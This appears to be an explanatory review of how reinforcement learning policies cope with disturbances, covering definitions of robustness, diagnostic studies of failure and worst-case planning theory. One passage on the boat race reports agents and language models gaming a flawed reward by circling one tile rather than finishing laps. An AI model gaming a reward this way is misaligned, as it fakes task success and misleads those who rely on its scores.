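# Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Unexpected Disturbances in Deployment

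## What a policy is, what a disturbance is, and what robust means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers usually train agents in a simulator, because training on physical robots is slow and crashes are expensive. Training produces a rule for choosing actions, called the policy. The policy then has to work in conditions that differ from the simulator's and sometimes include disturbances, such as a gust, a shove, a heavier load or a software tool that times out.

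Robustness is a policy's ability to keep working when a disturbance occurs. Moos, Hansel and colleagues, in their survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), define it as the ability to cope with variations or uncertainty in the environment. They add that designers pursue robustness to specific uncertainties, never to everything at once.

### A walker in a simulator

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a simulated two-legged robot from a widely used library of test environments. It has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, connected by six hinges. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. Every 0.008 seconds, the policy receives 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six hinges, and nine speeds. The policy then outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge.

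After each step, the simulator gives the walker 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort (a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques). An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds. It ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres, or tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees).

The return is the total reward over the episode. A walker that keeps up 2 metres per second earns about 3 points a step, or roughly 3,000 over the full episode, while one that falls at step 400 ends with about 1,200. Falling carries no separate penalty, so the walker loses only the points it would have earned by staying up.

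The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has five parts, (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the history. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

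J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead (0.8 seconds for the walker) counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

This formula depends on P, which during ordinary training is whatever the simulator computes. The default walker is never exposed to wind or shoves. The only irregularity is a random offset of at most 0.005 in each starting position and speed. Training therefore does little to teach the policy how to respond when the torso is tipping forward at a speed that only a shove produces.

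### Where a disturbance gets in

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks that places a "disruptor" at each stage of the loop between agent and environment. The environment is in a true state s, but the observation-disruptor gives the agent an altered state s̃, and the policy chooses an action a based on s̃. The action-disruptor changes a to ã, and the environment then responds to ã under altered dynamics P instead of the nominal dynamics P⁰. A disruptor can also alter the reward signal, but this matters only while the agent is still learning, since a finished policy no longer uses its reward.

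Their environment-disruptor covers both changes in the robot and outside interference. Counting these separately gives four entry points, which correspond to the four families of methods in the survey by Moos and colleagues.

| Entry point | Example for the walker | Term in the benchmark | Term in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A joint sensor reads two degrees off | Observation-disruptor | Observation robust |
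| Action | A hinge delivers less torque than the policy ordered | Action-disruptor | Action robust |
| Dynamics | The torso is heavier or longer than in training | Environment-disruptor, internal dynamic shift | Transition robust |
| Outside force or event | Someone shoves the torso; wind picks up | Environment-disruptor, external disturbance | Disturbance robust |

The two sets of terms match less closely than they appear to in the table. The benchmark's terms classify what goes wrong, while the survey's classify what a training method changes, and a method can change one thing to prepare for another. For example, a drop in floor friction has much the same effect as a force applied at the feet, so a designer can train against forces and hope this also protects against slippery floors. Such substitution has limits, because joint torques act within the body and no combination of torques at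 the six hinges exactly reproduces a push on the torso.

Disturbances can also occur together. The experiments in *Fuz-RL* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning under safety constraints, perturb observations, actions and dynamics separately and then all at once, because the combined effect need not equal the sum of the individual effects.

The same scheme applies to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. A call that times out is an action the environment failed to carry out, and a call that returns stale data gives the agent a false observation.

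### Shocks, steady pushes, drift and attacks

How long a disturbance lasts changes how the policy must respond. A single shove leaves the walker's body and surroundings unchanged, so the walker only has to recover its stride. A heavy backpack changes the effect of every later action. Because the torso's weight is not among the 17 numbers the policy receives, the same readings now require different torques, and a policy that uses only the current readings has no direct way to detect the added weight.

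Moos and colleagues describe how Tessler and colleagues (2019) built a separate mathematical model for each of these two cases. In both models, an adversary (a second learner that tries to lower the agent's return) competes with the agent for control of the action. For steady forces, such as an unexpected weight on a robot arm, the environment executes a weighted average of the two actions at every step, with weight 1 − η on the agent's action and η on the adversary's. For sudden pushes, the environment normally executes the agent's action, but with probability η it executes the adversary's instead. So η sets the strength of the interference in the first model and its frequency in the second.

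Slow drift is a third pattern. For a simulated four-legged robot, Gu and colleagues vary gravity along a sine curve during training, between the Earth's 9.81 metres per second squared and twice that, and vary the wind by a fifth in either direction. For their walker, they instead vary the length of the torso and the feet. Drift has no single starting moment, so it is hard to handle with a safeguard that acts only after an alarm.

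Disturbances also differ in whether anyone intends the harm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classifies robust methods by what they perturb and how adversarial they assume the perturbation to be. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) illustrates the difference in intent well because it keeps the disturbance's entry point fixed. It tested agents that recommend actions to relieve overloaded power lines, and corrupted only the agents' measurements, not the grid itself.

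Their random disturbances imitate faulty equipment. A fault lasts half an hour on average. It sets a reading to zero one time in five and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. Their deliberate disturbances change readings by at most 10%. They took this limit from earlier work, which held that a grid's own error checks miss changes of that size. One simulated attacker calculates at every step which small changes make the agent's best action look least attractive. Another uses reinforcement learning to choose when to attack.

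Chance faults have a frequency, so an average over them means something. An attacker goes for the weak spot, and then an average over attacks that nobody would choose is not very informative. (Designers may still want the adversarial test where no attacker exists, as a way to look for the worst that chance could do.)

### Three things people mean by "robust"

Suppose two walkers each face ten different shoves. Walker A withstands nine of them and earns a reward of 3,000 each time, but the tenth knocks it over almost at once and it earns 300. Walker B has a cautious, crouching gait and earns 2,400 under every shove. A has the better average, 2,730 against 2,400, but B has the better worst case, 2,400 against 300. Which one is more robust depends on the definition, and the literature has at least three.

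Under one definition, a policy is robust if its performance drops little on average. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a study of teams of agents that learn to work together. They define robustness as the expected return J(π, u) averaged over a distribution of disturbances u from the uncertainty set U, the range of disturbances under consideration.

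Another asks for a good worst case. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, define the goal as the policy with the highest worst-case return:

max over π of [ min over u in U of J(π, u) ]

This demand is stricter, and meeting it can lower the score. If walker B crouches even when nobody is shoving it, it gives up 600 points to guard against possible shoves. This sacrifice is usually called conservatism.

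Even a single study can use both definitions. Li and colleagues define robustness as an average, but when they vary physical properties such as mass, they run 50 trials and report the worst one. This is a reasonable way to test, but the results are not comparable with averages from other studies.

The last meaning of robustness is recovery after failure, which many researchers call resilience. Li and colleagues measure it by starting the agents in a state that a disturbance has already damaged, removing the disturbance, and measuring the return from then on. Their motivating example is a city's power grid in an earthquake, where robustness is how much of the supply stays on and resilience is how well the grid recovers afterwards. Tjhay and colleagues instead compare the rewards of a disturbed and an undisturbed agent over time, so their measure reflects both how far the reward drops and how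 long it stays down.

Recovery does not always accompany the other two. Li and colleagues found policies that perform reliably under continuous disturbance but fail when they start from an unusual state, often because training rarely included such states. They also found policies that recover from many bad starting points but keep making errors in fine control under steady noise.

Success rates can hide the difference. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) reports tests of ten language-model-based systems on 400 simulated household tasks. It measures recovery cost, which is the extra planning, movement and risk between a disruption and the return to normal progress, scaled by how much work was left. Two of the systems, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded 56.3% and 55.8% of the time, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8.

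By default, an episode of the standard walker task ends as soon as the walker falls. The task therefore cannot measure the most obvious kind of recovery, because a policy that could get back up scores no better than one that could not. Experimenters can turn this rule off, but they have to think of doing so.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Zouitine and colleagues also distinguish robustness from resilience, but they do so by emphasizing that a robust policy maintains its performance without further training.

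### From control theory to neural networks

The worst-case meaning comes from engineering. In the late 1970s, control theorists began to account in their designs for the fact that every mathematical model of a machine is somewhat wrong. In robust control, as the field came to be known, engineers design controllers that keep the machine stable and performing acceptably as long as the model's error stays within a stated bound. The best-known branch, H-infinity control, minimises a system's sensitivity to the worst disturbance.

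Morimoto and Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published as a conference paper in 2000 and a journal article in 2005. They treated a modelling error as a disturbance. If a real pendulum is heavier than the simulated one, it departs from its predicted path just as if something had pushed it. So they trained an actor, which controls the pendulum, together with a disturber, which looks for the most damaging push.

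Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller and an ordinary one to swing up a 1-kilogram pendulum and hold it upright, and both learned the task. When they then tripled the weight and raised the friction thirtyfold, the robust controller still succeeded and the ordinary one failed. The robust controller was also more conservative, needing more swings than the ordinary one on the original pendulum. The experiment used one simulated machine with two state variables, so it shows that the idea can work but not much about how widely it applies.

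Deep learning let researchers train policies for larger machines. In 2017 Pinto and colleagues used neural networks for both the agent and its adversary, and applied them to simulated robots, including walkers. In the same year Tobin and colleagues published an influential version of domain randomization, which trains a policy on many randomly altered copies of the environment. Both approaches are called robust, but they have different aims. Zouitine and colleagues point out that domain randomization maximises the average return over those copies, not the worst case, though they grant that it has worked convincingly in applications.

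### What "unexpected" can mean

A disturbance can be absent from a policy's training even though the designer knows about it. In what Gu and colleagues call post-training evaluation, the disruptor acts only during testing, for example by adding sensor noise. The experimenters chose that noise, set its size and wrote the code for it, but it is unexpected in the sense that it lies outside the training conditions.

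In the stronger sense, an unexpected disturbance is one that nobody listed in advance. For example, the designer of a walking robot may have considered changes in friction and body weight, but not a door swinging into the robot.

Formal guarantees deal with the weaker sense. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) is typical. It allows disturbances to follow any probability distribution, but assumes that their range is bounded and that the designer knows the bounds. The guarantee therefore covers a gust within the bounds, however rare, but not one beyond them.

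Researchers cannot sample disturbances that nobody has foreseen, so evidence about robustness in the stronger sense is always indirect. They usually train agents against one kind of disturbance, test them against another, and treat the second as a stand-in for the unforeseen. The results are mixed. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, agents that train against adversarial forces also cope better with changes in friction and mass. But Li and colleagues ran more than 82,000 experiments with 13 types of disturbance and found that robustness to one type does not reliably carry over to another. For example, policies that withstand noise in every agent's actions may fail when a single agent's observations are noisy.

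These findings are probably compatible. An extra force and a change in friction or mass both alter how the body moves, so training on one partly prepares a policy for the other. A false sensor reading changes the information the policy acts on, not how the body moves, so training a walker to brace against shoves doesn't necessarily teach it to handle false readings.

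## Diagnostic studies: why performance falls

If a walker's return drops from 3,000 to 300 after a shove, its training may not have included that posture, or its motors may have had no torque to spare. We can't tell which from the return alone. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) know what changed in their own experiments only because they made the changes themselves, and they note in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that identifying what changed from a drop in performance is still an open research problem.

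Knowing what changed in the environment isn't enough to explain why a policy performed badly. If a robot's torso is made heavier, for example, the policy might fail because it lacks memory, because the motors lack torque, or both. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary one and hold the rest fixed. There are at least five plausible causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

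| Cause | Mechanism | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Rare conditions barely affect the expected return, and absent ones don't affect it at all | Well isolated in small simulated tasks |
| Unfamiliar states | A push leads to states where training gave the network little or no guidance | Well isolated in small mazes; the build-up of errors is inferred |
| Chaos | The loop of policy and environment magnifies tiny differences | Measured directly; its share in lost return is less clear |
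| No memory | The same reading can call for different actions | Follows from logic; the size of the effect is mostly inferred |
| No slack | Training uses up spare motor capacity and exploits simulator errors | Mostly inferred |

### Rare conditions barely count in an average

Suppose a delivery drone can take two routes. The short one pays 10, but there is a 1% chance of a gust that turns the 10 into −100. The long one is sheltered and always pays 8. The expected returns are:

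short route: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

long route: 8

Training that maximises expected return therefore settles on the short route, which is the right choice as long as the chance of a gust stays at 1%. If that chance is p, the short route is worth 10 − 110p, which falls below 8 once p exceeds about 1.8%. At 5% the short route is worth only 4.5, but a policy that has finished training will still take it.

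So a small error in the odds is enough to cause the wrong choice, and low probabilities are hard to learn from experience. If each flight has a 1% chance of a gust, there is a 37% chance that 100 training flights include none. If the simulator has no gusts, the short route appears to be worth the full 10, however long the training lasts.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) uses a maze with the same structure. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. Crossing the zone therefore loses 6.4 points on average, and the short path still has the higher expected return. An ordinary learner took the short path and did badly whenever the guard was there.

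They then changed the objective to the average return over the worst 5% of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The long path is best by this measure, but a standard CVaR method failed to learn it. In most training steps, the worst 5% consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target, all with the same return of −32. The agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but the method discarded all of them because their returns were too high to fall in the worst 5%.

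The paper's method, CeSoR, starts by training on the average over all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, while running extra training episodes with more frequent guards and higher charges. This agent learned the long path. Without the gradual narrowing, it failed in the same way as the standard method, and without the extra guards, it went back to the short path. The maze and the basic learning rule stayed the same, so the agent's route depended on which episodes it learned from and how often guards appeared in them.

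Other researchers have found the same pattern in similar mazes. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the guard appeared in 15% or 10% of episodes, and the agent that ignores risk took the short path in all ten training runs at both settings. An existing risk-averse method found the long path in 60% of runs when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, but in only 30% of runs when it appeared in 10%. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also reports a risk-averse method that finds the long path in only some runs. Changing the objective is evidently not enough, because the agent still has to discover the safe path.

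*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) helps to rule out the possibility that poorly trained networks, rather than averaging, are to blame, because it compares planners, which choose each move by searching through simulated futures. Three planners that rank moves by expected return had severe encounters with the guard about 60 times on average. Two planners that also consider the spread of possible returns averaged 1.3 and 0.

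Greenberg and colleagues also tested a rarer condition than those in the mazes, using a driving game in which the agent follows another car for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds there is a 0.2% chance that the leading car brakes hard, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. The agent trained to maximize average return followed closely and occasionally crashed. CeSoR's agent kept a longer distance and avoided these crashes, and its penalties in the worst 1% of episodes were 28% lower. This required a simulator that already included hard braking, because giving more weight to bad episodes doesn't prepare an agent for a disturbance that never occurs in training.

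### States the policy never practised

As a policy improves, its training data become narrower. Once a walker has learned to walk, most of its data come from nearly identical strides. If a shove tips it into an unusual posture, the network computes its six torques by extrapolating from those strides. Poor torques lead to a stranger posture, where the next torques may be worse.

The "lava world" in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid-based problems for studying safety, was an early test of how agents handle unfamiliar situations. The agent has to cross a lake of lava on a bridge to reach a goal. Researchers trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on one layout, then moved the bridge up or down by one cell. In the new layouts, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, against a maximum of around 40. These averages leave out the worst quarter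 of training runs. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

The agents received the entire grid as input at every step, so they had the information they needed. But the lava never moved in training, so a memorised sequence of moves scored just as well as a policy that used the lava's position. *AI Safety Gridworlds* stresses another explanation, that standard algorithms ignore risk. That could explain why an agent walks too close to the edge, but it hardly explains why one spends an episode bumping into a wall. Unfamiliar input seems the more likely cause, though the test didn't separate the two explanations.

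*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) adapts the problem by counting agents that fall into the lava separately from those that merely get stuck, because an average return combines the two outcomes. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adapts the changed-layout problem, using it to test a safeguard that replaces unsafe actions.

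Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the lava problem to four language models from 2025, without explaining the goal or the rewards. The average scores ranged from −54.7 to −6.5. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini moved upward into the lava after wrongly concluding that it was lined up with the gap. The scores mostly reflect difficulty in reading the grid, not difficulty with a changed layout, because the models had no task-specific training and so had no training layout to depart from. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the lava problem itself, scores rose steadily, and validation scores rose at a similar rate. This fits the idea that unfamiliarity caused the poor performance, but training directly on the problem probably makes it easier than the one the 2017 agents faced.

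A cleaner test must push the agent somewhere it could have gone during training. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) designed such a test, the Frozen T-Maze, in *Bad Habits*. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it. It then has to walk to the far end and choose the goal of the same colour. It receives +1 for the right goal or −1 for the wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 per step.

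In an experiment by Suau and colleagues, a trained agent moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows the shortest path to its goal. Once it has moved, its position reveals which signal it saw, so the network can safely ignore the signal. At test time, a patch of ice in the middle slides the agent between the upper and lower paths. The agent then often heads for the wrong goal, even though the goals and rewards are unchanged and the new paths had been possible all along.

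With PPO, a popular algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, the return on the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the agent settled into its two paths, so further training made the agent less robust. DQN, an algorithm that also learns from stored experience, handled the ice perfectly when it stored 100,000 steps, but its performance on the ice declined too when it stored only the latest 10,000. This comparison isolates the effect of varied training data, because the algorithm and the maze stay the same. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones during training also prevented the decline.

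However, random actions were not enough in a second maze, where the agent has to collect a key before opening a door. Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem occurs in realistic tasks, but they cite earlier studies in which agents in richer environments relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, reports more examples.

*Explore-Go* (2024) gives a similar explanation involving a different shortcut. If an agent trains only on the states along its best paths, the background colour may happen to predict the right direction, and the network may learn to rely on the colour instead of the layout. Training on more of the reachable states removes this correlation.

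It is harder to find out which feature of an unfamiliar state causes a failure. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that states reached by a different policy tend to differ from the usual ones in several ways at once. It recommends also changing individual features in the simulator, even if this produces states that no policy could reach.

In the maze, the ice pushes the agent, the agent chooses the wrong goal, and the episode ends, so the results don't show errors building up. A walker's errors could plausibly compound after a shove, but that is an extrapolation from these results.

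### Small differences that grow

Studies of chaos measure this kind of growth directly, though for far smaller pushes. A system is chaotic if two nearly identical starts lead to very different outcomes, even without any randomness. The usual measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. If δ₀ is the gap between two starting states and δₜ is the gap after t steps, then

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (δ₀ → 0) (1/t) ln(δₜ / δ₀)

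The gap between the two runs grows roughly as e^(λt), so the runs converge if λ is negative. At λ = 0.16 per step, the gap doubles about every 4.3 steps, and a gap of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 58 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, called the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. This is a little too strict, because an error grows only 2.7-fold in that time, and a very small error can stay harmless for longer.

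Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ for trained policies on seven simulated tasks. In the three simplest, the policy moves a point to a target, balances a pole on a cart, or swings the pole up and then balances it. In the other four, a two-legged walker stands, walks or runs, or a "cheetah" runs. They trained each of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) three times on each task. For each trained policy, they shifted 20 starting states by 0.0001 and tracked the gaps between the original and shifted runs over 1,000 steps. They also measured λ for the same systems with no control.

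Without control, λ was zero on every task. With SAC and TD3, it was negative on the three simple tasks, so small errors died out, but with Dreamer V3 it was slightly positive even on those tasks. On the walker and cheetah tasks, λ was positive for all three algorithms, although the gaps between runs stayed bounded. In one example, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the run visibly different after about 50 steps and changed the total reward.

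Young and Pugeault next tried to reduce the chaos in policies trained with Dreamer V3, which learns a model that predicts future states. They had the model predict three futures from the same start and penalised the policy when these diverged. They then added random noise to the observations of policies trained without noise. In the table, "return" is the score without noise, out of a maximum of 1,000.

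| Task | λ, standard | λ, with penalty | Return, standard | Return, with penalty | Better under noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 | No result reported |
| Balance pole | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 | Yes |
| Swing up pole | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 | Yes |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 | About the same |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 | Yes |
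| Walker, run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 | Yes |
| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 | About the same |

The penalty helped on four of the six tasks with noise results, but the gains don't match the changes in λ. The standing walker had the largest drop in λ but no clear gain under noise. On the swing-up task, the policy handled noise better even though λ rose. The penalty may therefore help partly for reasons other than reduced chaos.

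The standard policy for the standing walker had the highest λ in the table and nearly the maximum return. The walker's limbs moved unpredictably, but it stayed on its feet. The exponent λ describes what happens to tiny differences, so it doesn't show whether a walker survives a real shove, and a walker whose policy damps tiny errors could still fall over after a large one.

The comparison with uncontrolled machines also can't establish whether walking requires chaos, because an uncontrolled walker has a λ of zero but collapses. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) later showed that walking does not require it. The study recorded each trained policy's best run out of 128, then trained the policy further with a reward for staying close to that run. For SAC on the walker's walking task, λ fell from 0.0661 to 0.0047 while the return barely changed (975.7 before, 974.4 after). On a walking humanoid,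 λ fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034 and the return rose slightly, from 919.6 to 939.7.

The proposed explanation is that the usual reward constrains only part of the body. For the humanoid, it depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the other parts can drift without penalty. The results for PPO were weaker. On the walker's walking task, λ rose slightly, from 0.0455 to 0.0526. PPO had barely learned the humanoid tasks to begin with, so its lower exponents there mean little.

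These experiments show that trained policies create chaos that the task doesn't require. For the humanoid trained with SAC, they also link this chaos to lost return, because some of the standard policy's runs ended in falls that the retrained policy avoided. It is still unclear how much the chaos contributes to failures after large disturbances.

### One reading, two explanations

A hypothetical drone tries to hover over a target. Its policy uses only the drone's current position and speed, and accelerates it towards the target at 2 metres per second squared for every metre of distance. If a steady wind pushes the drone away at 1 metre per second squared, it comes to rest half a metre downwind, where the two accelerations cancel.

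The drone's sensors then read "half a metre off, not moving". They would read the same in still air if the drone had just stopped in the wrong place by mistake. In still air a gentle push back is enough, but in the wind the drone needs that push plus a constant acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. As with the walker's heavy backpack, a policy without memory can't distinguish the two cases. A more aggressive policy would reduce the offset but not remove it. A policy with a memory of the last few seconds could detect that the offset isn't shrinking and push harder. Control engineers have long done this by adding up past errors, and some policies learn to do something similar from recent history.

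A fixed policy without memory can't give two answers to the same input, so this part of the argument needs no experiment. It is unclear how much of the performance loss in practice comes from missing memory. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey, cites studies in which recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, made policies more resilient. The survey gives two reasons for this: a recurrent network can detect that the dynamics have changed, and it depends less on any single bad reading. Either could raise the score under disturbance, so a higher score doesn't prove that the policy detected a change such as wind.

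A policy with memory may not use it. The agents in the Frozen T-Maze could remember the signal, but training with PPO led them to ignore it.

### No slack, and simulator errors

The standard walker's penalty for running all six hinges at full torque is only 0.006 points per step, so in training even a speed gain of 0.01 metres per second, which earns 0.01 points, outweighs it. But a hinge already at its torque limit can't push harder when someone shoves the walker, and the nominal return doesn't measure this loss of reserve torque.

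Simulator errors can mislead training in a similar way. If the simulated floor gives each foot slightly too much grip, training will favour gaits that depend on the extra grip, and those gaits will do worse on a real floor. Schott and colleagues describe how policies lose performance when they move from a simulator to the real world, but that loss could also come from errors the policy never exploited.

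Experiments clearly show that optimization exploits loopholes in rewards. In the "boat race" from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a boat earns points for entering certain tiles in the right direction, and it can earn them by going back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Rainbow and A2C both learned to do this. Çağatan and Zhao found the same in language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which reached a reward of about 22 while their score for actual laps ended near zero. Both experiments involved a flawed reward and no disturbance. They make it likely that training also exploits flaws in simulated physics, but they don't show how often this happens or how much it reduces robustness.

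Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Planning for Change*, illustrate how hard it is to trace a failure in a realistic task. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a block to a goal. In training, the goal stayed still within each episode and the table had uniform friction, but in the tests the goal could move and friction varied across the table. They judged that the largest mismatch appeared once the arm touched the block, so at first contact they switched from the learned policy to a controller that keeps adjusting to the measured distance from the goal.

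The diagnosis is reasonable, but the switch replaces the whole policy during the pushing phase. An improvement could mean that the original policy had never practised on such surfaces, that it couldn't infer the friction from a single reading, or that it had come to depend on the uniform table. The same ambiguity arises when real robots fail to recover from a push. Researchers could test more directly whether a policy leaves too little spare motor torque by recording how close each motor is to its limit when the push arrives, and repeating the push with a policy trained under tighter torque limits.

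## Theory: planning for the worst case

Planning for the worst case instead of the average is one way to avoid neglecting rare conditions. Theorists can solve this problem exactly for some uncertainty sets, but the assumptions they need also make the plans cautious.

### The robust Markov decision process

In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, analysed Markov decision processes in which the transition rule P may be any member of a set U. The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over U. The return under each P is still averaged over chance events, and the worst case is taken only over the choice of P.

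The problem is a kind of game in which the agent picks a policy, and then an imaginary opponent, which researchers call nature, picks the rule in U that gives that policy the lowest return.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes building the set from data by estimating each transition probability from past observations and letting it vary by a margin, which can be narrower where there are more observations. If there is a 95% chance that the set contains the true transition probabilities, there is at least a 95% chance that the policy's true expected return is no lower than the computed worst case.

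Ordinary planning rests on the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the best return obtainable from there:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The robust version inserts a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that nature may choose from after action a in state s. For example, if the chance of a gust on the delivery drone's short route can be anything from 0 to 5%, that route is worth 4.5 in the worst case, so the planner takes the sheltered route, which is worth 8.

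A computer can solve the robust equation the same way as the ordinary one. It starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, 69 rounds at least halve the error.

### Rectangular sets and what they cost

The robust equation lets nature choose separately for every state and action. This is valid only if the set U allows every combination of those choices. Such a set is called rectangular, because a rectangle likewise contains every pairing of its permitted x and y values. Each minimum in the equation is then a small problem that can be solved separately.

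If a constraint links the states, even evaluating a single fixed policy can be very hard. Grand-Clément's proof can be explained with a road map. A traveller moves at random between towns, with probabilities that nature sets, and earns 1 point at each visit home. The worst case for the traveller is therefore long round trips. The constraint is that the probabilities of arriving at each town must add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it do.

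Under this constraint, the average trip home can't take more steps than there are towns. The traveller's return reaches its theoretical minimum only if the roads allow a tour that visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore also determine whether such a tour exists. Determining that is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

There is little room to avoid the rectangular assumption. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied which sets allow planners to use an equation of this kind. In the later work, Grand-Clément proves that among closed, bounded and convex sets, only rectangular ones make the equation correct for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount. ("Rectangular" here includes a looser kind, in which nature chooses separately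 at each state but makes one joint choice for all the actions there.)

The drawback is that a rectangular set can include implausible scenarios. Suppose a drone flies out along a valley and back. Each leg takes 15 minutes against the wind and 8 minutes with it, and the battery lasts 25 minutes. In a steady wind from either direction, the round trip takes 23 minutes. A rectangular set allows the wind to vary independently on each leg, so the worst case is a headwind both ways. That trip would take 30 minutes, so the planner would keep the drone on the ground.

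Another example from Grand-Clément helps to show how much the choice of set matters. An agent chooses between two actions again and again. One leads to a state worth 1 point and the other to a state worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always chose correctly would collect 49.7. The best return that any policy can guarantee depends on what nature controls:

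| What nature chooses | Best guarantee | Policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is the good one, once and for all | 49.3 | Guess the first time, then remember the result |
| A probability p that action 1 leads to the good state, with 1 − p for action 2 | 24.9 | Pick at random every time |
| The two probabilities separately | 0 | Any policy, since nature can make both actions bad |

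The robust equation above covers only the last row. The looser kind of rectangularity covers the middle row, where the best policy has to randomize. Remembering the past doesn't help in either row, because some policy without memory is always optimal for convex rectangular sets. This makes planning simpler, but the model then assigns no value to working out which world the agent is in, even though doing so would help a drone hovering in a steady wind.

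Some planning problems with non-rectangular sets can still be solved. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, nature may depart from the nominal rule at most k times in an episode, and the planner adds a count of past departures to the state. This would suit a walker that faces one or two shoves per episode. But Grand-Clément points out that the agent has to know when a departure has occurred, which the sequence of states may not reveal. A hard shove is easy to detect, but the effect of a slightly slippery patch of floor may look like ordinary variation.

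Other uncertainty sets build all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors. The planning problem for these sets is solvable if rewards don't depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément shows that in that case each policy has the same worst-case return as under the corresponding rectangular set, so the shared structure doesn't make the plan any less cautious.

### The H-infinity game

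A robust Markov decision process puts a hard boundary around what nature can do. H-infinity control instead allows disturbances of any size and limits the damage in proportion. As Moos and colleagues explain in their survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, it minimizes the largest possible ratio of the system's output, such as tracking errors, to the disturbance that caused it. In squared terms, for a system that starts at its target, the designer wants

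(accumulated cost) ÷ (disturbance energy) ≤ b

where the energy is the sum of the squared disturbances and b is a chosen number. This is the same as requiring that the cost minus b times the energy never rises above zero. The result is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The controller minimizes this difference and nature maximizes it, so b acts as a price that nature pays for each unit of energy.

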